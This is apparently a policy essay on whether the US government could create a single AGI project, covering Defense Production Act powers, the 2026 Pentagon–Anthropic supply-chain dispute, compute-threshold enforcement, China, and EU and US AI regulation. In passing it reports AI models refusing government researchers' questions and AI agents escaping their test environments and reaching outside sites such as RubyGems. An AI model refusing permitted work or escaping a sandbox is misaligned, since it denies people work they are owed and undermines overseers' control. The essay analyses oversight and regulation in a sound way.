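Intelsat, the programme that gave its potential rivals a share, kept its position longest. Sharing ownership may have helped, since a European country that already owned part of the system had less reason to build another. But European countries also lacked the technology at first and built regional satellites once they had it, so shared ownership may have delayed competition without removing their wish to compete.

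### The limits of historical comparison

If each of the four choices had only two options, there would be 16 possible kinds of project, too many for a handful of cases to cover. The cases also differ in technology, decade and politics. For example, CERN's collider took much longer than Intelsat's first satellites, but this doesn't show whether equal voting slows a project down, because a 27-kilometre collider is also harder to build than a small satellite. Williams's study answers a much narrower question, but it is much stronger evidence because she could compare hundreds of similar genes within one case.

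A short list of programmes is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If 45% of programmes like these eventually had a terrible accident, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) that five programmes all avoided one. Even a record free of such accidents would therefore not have shown that the risk was low, and this record is not free of them.

These cases are also listed because they are famous, which biases the sample. People know how long GCHQ's secret lasted because academics rediscovered it and GCHQ then chose to disclose it. A discovery that another agency made in 1970 and nobody has found since would be missing from the record, so the known cases probably understate how long secrets last. Hidden accidents are missing too, and Sverdlovsk might have stayed hidden if the Soviet Union had survived. Ordinary failures get less attention than CERN, so international laboratories may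 look better than they are.

The biggest difference from AGI is that none of these programmes made something that could do research itself. Cocks's method stayed secret for about 40 months while academics worked towards it without AI. If outside researchers had AI that made them ten times as fast, the same secret might last four months. The secret project's lead might keep growing if only it had such AI.

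## Could a government set up a single project, and what would it have to forbid?

For a project to be the only one with AI that can do research, a government would have to bring the work together and then stop everyone else from doing it. An American president could try to bring the work together under existing law, but banning it elsewhere would almost certainly require a new act of Congress, which would not bind China.

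### The legal routes

| Route | What it could compel | What it could not compel |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Companies to fill government orders first, and perhaps to accept new contracts or give up chips | Owners to hand over a company, or researchers to stay |
| Contracts | Whatever a company has agreed to, including vetted staff | A company that refuses to sign |
| Secrecy orders | Inventors to keep a patent application secret | Silence about ideas nobody tried to patent |
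| Equity stake | Whatever the votes or vetoes attached to the shares allow | Other companies to stop |
| Merger with an antitrust exemption | Nothing, since it only permits a merger | Unwilling companies to merge |
| New statute | Companies to sell to the government or stop frontier training | Anyone to work for the project, or foreign countries to obey |

A president who took over OpenAI today without authority from Congress would probably lose in court. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to help supply the Korean War. In 1953 it let four of the law's seven parts expire, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president would want that power most for taking over an AI company. President Truman did not rely on it in April 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court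 ruled within two months that he had needed authority from Congress.

The remaining powers are still broad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in the Act's first part. One lets the government require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. The Pentagon uses this power regularly, and few people dispute it. The other lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but has hardly used it since.

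Nobody knows whether the second power could make a company build something it doesn't already sell. Some federal agencies think it could. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that if Congress had meant to allow that, it should have said so clearly. Government regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. A court would therefore probably be more willing to uphold an order for priority access to an existing model than an order to train a new one.

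The allocation power might also help exclude rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that a president could reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. It calls this a "de-facto ban" and says the feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The president would have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to national defence, and that he could not meet the need without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The newest AI chips could well meet that test. But an order to take all of them would cut off hospitals, banks and cloud customers, and the companies would sue within days.

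The Act cannot make staff stay. A president cannot use it to impose employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, so researchers could resign the day after their company joined the project. The government could offer them more money to stay and prosecute them if they revealed secrets, but OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power employees have when they threaten to leave together.

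The president's powers under the Act are also temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress has since renewed them for short periods, and they will expire in December 2026 unless it renews them again (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April. It would extend the Act to 2031 but restrict the compulsory powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Since a president can declare a national emergency himself, the restriction would not stop a president who was determined to use these powers.

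### Routes that need consent

Contracts are the least dramatic route and probably the most useful. A contract can require vetted staff, a closed site and government ownership of the results. It can also allow the government to classify the work, because the government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or had produced for it. Atomic secrets are the main exception. A 1951 law lets officials keep patent applications secret, but AI companies can avoid it by not applying for a patent, which they don't need in order to use a training method.

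Money would not be the main obstacle. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for its work under the Defense Production Act in 2027, including large sums for chemicals, minerals and munitions. That is well above the $18 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in early 2026, but far below the cost of a project the size of Apollo.

Merging the companies could also break antitrust law, which forbids mergers that would substantially reduce competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could decide not to object, as Bostrom imagines, but states and rival companies can sue too. The Defense Production Act partly addresses this through "voluntary agreements", which let companies cooperate on defence needs and give them a legal defence against antitrust suits. The power to make these agreements does not expire with the rest of the Act, according to the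 Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). But the agreements seem better suited to sharing security methods or chips than to combining whole companies, and no company has to take part.

A new statute could do much more. Congress could exempt a merger from antitrust law, require a licence for large training runs, and make unlicensed runs a crime. It gave the government a similar monopoly on atomic energy in 1946, but that monopoly displaced almost no private business. Taking over today's AI companies would displace a great deal, and the constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake implies that OpenAI was worth over $600 billion at the end of 2025, more than the government would spend in two years at the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP. Banning frontier training without a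 takeover would cost the government less at first, but the companies would surely argue in court that the ban had destroyed the value of their property.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government nearly tested some of these powers in 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree.

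Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not comply. Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that officials also threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its own work and its contractors'. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic's technology as essential to national defence and the other treats it as a danger.

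Rozenshtein thought the legal answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the product. Neither argument was certain to win, though the broad allocation power favoured the government. Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals would look much more like demanding a new product, and might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech.

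No court ruled on the question. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reports that on that Friday President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act in favour of the supply-chain label, with six months for the military to switch suppliers.

Hegseth applied the label on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first, finding that the law was about the risk of sabotage by an adversary and that the government had illegally punished the company for speaking out. The court permanently blocked the designation under that law.

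In the other case, however, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The second law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that bad intentions were not required. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority was persuaded by two incidents, in which Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency and the company had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a model might refuse to work in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law too required malicious intent.

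In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the majority's reasoning. It points out that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm asks whether, on that reasoning, a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by warning that it would cut off a customer who didn't pay.

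On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive.

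The dispute so far suggests that the government can hurt a company that refuses its terms but may find it hard to get what it wants. Anthropic lost defence work but kept its restrictions, and investors still bought its shares. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because OpenAI and others would sell to it. A government trying to bring every leading developer into one project would not have that option, since any company it excluded would carry on as a competitor.

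The government could still use the label as a threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government might now apply it to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants. A company that depended on defence contracts might join a merger to avoid the label. Aschenbrenner presumably had this kind of pressure in mind when he put "voluntarily" in quotation marks in his prediction that companies would merge.

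### What Washington is planning

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force had no budget and no legal authority of its own. It cannot seize companies, merge them or stop a training run. But its leaders keep the powers of their existing jobs, and Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments.

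The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing it. The report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's reported charter also has it consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards.

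Little of this points towards a single project. Clayton has mentioned the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk, and both supervise many private firms. He does share supporters' assumption that "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

Calls to nationalise AI companies come mostly from people on the left, such as Ackerman and Senator Sanders. But Trump's government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with small stakes, subsidies and dependence on government orders, and that by this standard it has already begun.

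Even a small stake can give a government some control if it comes with special rights. In 2025 the U.S. government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI company could let him veto a release, or perhaps block a delay. Kalash would avoid this by putting the shares in a separate fund with few or no voting rights. He worries that a government will be less willing to investigate a company it partly owns or enforce competition law against it. His solution would protect regulators' independence but remove the public control that Sanders wants.

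None of these stakes would create a single project by itself. Sanders's plan to take half of every leading company could lead to one, because a government with that many votes could push the companies to merge and could also grant the antitrust approval.

After the midterm elections on 3 November, the old Congress, which sits until January, still had to deal with government funding and other laws due to expire on 11 December. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed more short extensions as one likely result. A law creating a single project would be a much bigger undertaking. It would need the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto, and normally 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so in practice both parties would have to support it.

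The two parties might agree more easily on limiting presidential power. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, objected in February that using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic would destroy support for it in both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The elections probably matter more for oversight than for new laws, because the majority in either house can demand documents and summon officials without the president's consent.

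### What exclusivity would forbid

If Congress created the project, making it the only one would require the government to forbid other large training runs, find any that happened anyway, and stop them. Most proposals define "large" by the amount of compute used, measured in FLOP, because a government can estimate that before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained.

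The United States has used a compute threshold before. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. The order did not forbid anything, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, which is close to what Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024. A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need a third of that in a year and a ninth, or about 10²⁶, in two. The next table shows how many H100 chips would be needed to train the model in 100 days if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The last column assumes each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

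| Years from now | FLOP needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 135 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 15 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |

If the limit stayed at 10²⁷ FLOP, after two years anyone could legally train a model that would take 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. The government could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to watch many more people. Almost nobody could hide 290,000 chips and the power station to run them, but 3,600 chips could fit in an ordinary-looking data centre. That is about one in every 4,800 of the world's H100 equivalents, by Stanford HAI's count. With newer chips, even fewer would be needed.

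A successful project might slow this process by employing most of the best researchers and keeping their methods secret. If the compute needed fell 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would take almost six years to fall by a factor of ten, rather than about two. But one leaked method could undo several years of that delay at once.

The limit would also have to count all the compute used to train a model, across every run and company. Otherwise, one company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another could continue training it, with each staying within the law. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which a limit on training would not prevent.

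### Watching the chips

Enforcement would probably start with chips, because few companies make the leading ones. The government could require a register of owners, make cloud companies report large customers, and send inspectors to big data centres. *Safety Features* also proposes research on building controls into the chips themselves, which might, for example, stop a chip from joining an unlicensed cluster. This would help only with new chips, so people would have to replace or register the millions of existing ones, which have no such controls.

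Inspectors would then have to tell forbidden training apart from permitted work. Companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so a ban on large data centres would shut down much of the AI industry along with its frontier research. A company might disguise a training run as customer traffic or divide it among several sites. Chips training one model usually exchange much more data than chips serving separate customers. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of noticing the training if they had access to the network, but not if they could see only the electricity bill.

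Open-weight developers would need their own rules, because a limit on new training would not affect models that are already public. Anyone can download one and improve it while staying under the limit. The government could forbid Americans to publish or retrain the most capable models, but the courts might treat a ban on publishing as a restriction on speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, though the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. Nobody has settled whether weights, which people cannot read as they read code, deserve the same protection. An American ban would also not remove copies from foreign servers.

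Enforcement on this scale would give the government detailed knowledge of what companies and universities do with their computers. Some of this knowledge could be useful even without a single project, for instance to enforce safety tests. But an exclusive project would need it permanently, and an official looking for unlicensed AI could also use it to find out what the government's critics were building.

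### China

An American statute would close American companies but not Chinese ones. The government would then have to persuade China to agree to the same limit, or accept a rival project, which would risk a race and leave the American project exclusive only at home. An agreement would probably run into the same dispute over inspections as the nuclear talks of 1946. The falling threshold makes an agreement harder, because the two governments would have to negotiate a lower number every year or two, or decide in advance how fast it should fall.

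China does not seem to have merged its AI developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax release competing models, and private companies own most of the leading laboratories. If the government had put them under a single management, it would have little reason to let them publish so many similar models and compete for the same customers.

The Chinese state nevertheless has more ways to direct its companies than the American government does. State bodies have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). The following month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Chinese government's October proposal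 to restrict exports of advanced models would give it more say over what these companies release.

These measures would make a merger easier, but they are not evidence that one has begun. A secret state project could already exist alongside the companies, perhaps in the military, and outsiders would learn little about it from the companies' public competition. But it would need researchers and many chips, so outsiders might notice if several companies lost senior staff at once, stopped publishing, or gave up data centres they had just built. A government that cites a Chinese merger to justify an American one should first have to produce evidence of this kind.

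## Could rules for several developers achieve the same ends?

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger partly because they think governments could get many of its benefits by regulating several companies. Whether governments could do so depends on what regulators can make a company do. At the end of 2026, they can require a fair amount in Europe and much less in the United States.

### What Europe can enforce

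The European Union's AI Act covers any company, including American and Chinese companies, that supplies a general-purpose model in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

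The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some covered security and outside testing, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. Both replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it has not fined either company over the breaches.

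The companies could argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the EU could punish a company for an escape but might not be able to demand precautions beforehand. This matters for AGI because a company could use its most dangerous model for its own research and never sell it.

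Regulators also rely on companies to report their own failures. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged one lapse, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, and OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office now has a channel for whistleblowers. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it should depend less on what companies tell it.

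### What American rules require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. According to Lawfare, their main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Both require these companies to publish a safety plan and report certain incidents, but neither lets officials block a model. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315, which adds outside audits.

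California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could lose its best model to a spy without having to report the theft under this law. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if it met a separate test for models that deceive their developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

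The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. The accord has four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord is voluntary. It sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's audit might be much stricter than another's.

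In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. The administration may also let them set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have one, FINRA, which can expel firms. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokers to belong, whereas an AI company that left a voluntary body could carry on as before.

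### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic has so far gone further, giving six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

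Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and evaluators with its level of access need approval to publish. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess, which seems right because a consultant with a large contract to protect has a reason to soften its criticism.

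On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Access like METR's should reveal problems that a rival could never find by sending requests to a finished model. But METR can only tell the public what it finds, and it cannot stop a training run.

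| Instrument | What it can make a developer do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Answer questions, submit to tests, reduce risks, withdraw a model, pay a fine | Formal questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and report some incidents | In force, but no known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | None, as it starts in January 2027 |
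| Illinois's SB 315 | Accept outside audits | None known |
| White House accord | Nothing, because it is voluntary | Companies have agreed dates for auditors and standards |
| Embedded evaluators | Only what the company has agreed to | METR at Anthropic, four assessors at OpenAI |

### Would fines slow the race?

Adding a fine to the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a rough idea of how large fines would have to be. Suppose a team that takes no precautions pays a fine of p, measured as a share of the value of building safe AI first, and a team that takes half the precautions pays half. The fine adds ε × p to the cost of cutting safety by a tiny amount, ε, and leaves the gain unchanged, so the teams settle on a safety level of

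s = (μ/e) × (1/n + p).

With six teams, and μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 83% without a fine. A fine worth 3% of the prize lowers it only to 80%. The fine would have to be worth a third of the prize to lower the chance to 50%, the same level that merging six teams into two would achieve. If regulators caught only one violation in three, the fine would have to be worth the whole prize.

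The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' sales, and a company that expects to build AGI probably values winning at far more than a year's sales. Fines of this size may well improve paperwork and incident reports, but they are unlikely to make a company give up a lead. Regulators would do better to threaten to refuse permission to train or release a model, because that could stop the company from winning. The Decoder reports that Amodei has now called for something like this in the United States, with mandatory outside tests of four kinds of risk and an agency that could block or withdraw a model, much as the aviation authority can ground an aircraft.

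A binding rule would also let a careful company slow down without losing ground to other companies under the same rule. Neither an American rule nor an American merger would cover a developer in China. The EU's AI Act does cover Chinese developers that sell models in Europe, though the EU cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Security, testing and benefits

Rules could provide much of the security that a merger would, though thieves would still have several developers to target. A government could require every developer to reach one of RAND's security levels, and Belfield suggests raising the requirement as models become more dangerous, with intelligence agencies helping at the top levels. The government could also require companies to keep each new model on an isolated network until it passes its tests.

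Regulators may even be better placed than a single project to catch dangerous models. An inspector who visits five companies can see that one of them skips a test the other four consider essential, while a single project has no other developers to compare itself with. But inspecting five companies takes more experts, who are scarce and can usually earn more at the companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to act quickly.

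None of these laws and agreements is meant to share AI's benefits among countries. An American state project might not share them either, so only an international project that deliberately shared its income would do better than regulated companies on this point.

### Inspectors instead of a joint laboratory

Some critics of a "CERN for AI" think it distracts governments from creating an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They argue that a new public laboratory would start years behind the leading companies and do little for safety unless those companies stopped. Merging all the companies during a pause might help a great deal, but they think it is unrealistic. They want governments to agree first on "red lines", things no developer may do, and then to set up an agency to check that developers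 comply.

This argument assumes that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement, not research. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe, inspectors can stop dangerous work but can't tell a company how to do it safely. The nuclear precedent also suggests that governments need not wait for agreement on red lines before they start training inspectors, since countries founded the IAEA in 1957, 11 years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

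Belfield describes how such a system might grow. Each country would first require companies to notify it of large training runs. Later it would require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually companies would need its permission to start one, just as some governments already require permission for rocket launches and certain dangerous biology experiments. Auditors would check how large data centres were using their chips, and regulators could block the release of a model that failed independent tests.

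An International AI Agency would then make the national rules consistent, inspect companies and data centres, and help other countries use AI. That help would give poorer countries a reason to join. The IAEA similarly promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and 178 of the UN's 193 members had joined it when Belfield wrote. His agency would inspect individual projects, whereas a rival proposal would certify whole countries, as the international aviation body does. He also proposes a separate agreement that would let only countries with certified rules import the newest chips. A fourth institution would have the United States and its allies build frontier models together, but the other three would work without it.

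Critics of the comparison with the IAEA object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or count like uranium. Belfield replies that training frontier models takes enormous and visible data centres. That is true now, but it will become less true each year if training becomes more efficient. Critics also call the IAEA a failure, and Belfield answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful. But it has had serious failures, such as in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA gained wider powers only after the programme was discovered.

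Belfield wrote in September 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's order on reporting large training runs. The United States is therefore further from his first step, a requirement to notify the government, than when he proposed it.

### A laboratory only for safety

Governments and companies could also build a joint laboratory that studies safety and leaves frontier development to others, which is the kind of CERN for AI that Chatham House mainly considers. It could pay for work that no company would pay for alone. If a new way of testing models cost $100 million to develop and was worth $40 million to each of five companies, none would develop it alone, but all five would gain if each contributed $20 million.

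In the racing model, complete safety lowers a team's speed by one point. If better methods reduced that loss to c points, the teams would choose a safety level of μ/(n × e × c), because skipping precautions would gain them less. With six teams, and μ and e at 1, cutting the loss to a third of a point would lower the chance of disaster from 83% to 50%. Merging the six teams into two would lower the risk equally, but it would also concentrate power. Nobody knows whether research could reduce the loss of speed that much.

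Besides the problems of access and staffing that Chatham House raised, the laboratory would have to decide what counts as safety research. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as safety work but also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A company could also ignore the laboratory's findings unless regulators turned them into requirements.

### How supporters of a merger reply

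Supporters of a merger doubt that regulators can keep up. Amodei, who wants regulation, admits the problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. It also notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In the EU's investigation, for example, formal proceedings may not begin until January, six months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That delay is longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies. By the time a regulator recalls a model, its developer may have replaced it with another. Evaluators who already work inside a company could react much faster if they had the power to stop anything.

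Companies can also lobby. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Technology companies opposed it, and after negotiations with the governor, the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million and the ban was dropped. But a single project would have lobbyists too, and a government that depended on the project for national security might find them harder to refuse.

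A company might also leave a jurisdiction to avoid its rules. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days. A company that left Europe would lose customers but could go on training the same models in America. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so the American government could also press the EU to back down. American rules would be the hardest to escape for a company that needs American chips, data centres and staff.

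The last reply is that voluntary terms fail when the stakes rise. If Mowshowitz is right, Altman's pledge of employee-level access had shrunk nine weeks later. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more open as its talks went on, but neither company has yet had to choose between following an evaluator's advice and being first to AGI.

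These are good reasons to want binding rules. But a merger would also need a new law, and a Congress willing to pass one could instead create an agency with the power to license training runs. Supporters of a merger would answer that the agency would need political support every time it refused a licence, while Congress would have to merge the companies only once. However, the merged project would still need a regulator that could refuse it permission, and that regulator would face a government-funded organisation with no rivals to report its wrongdoing.
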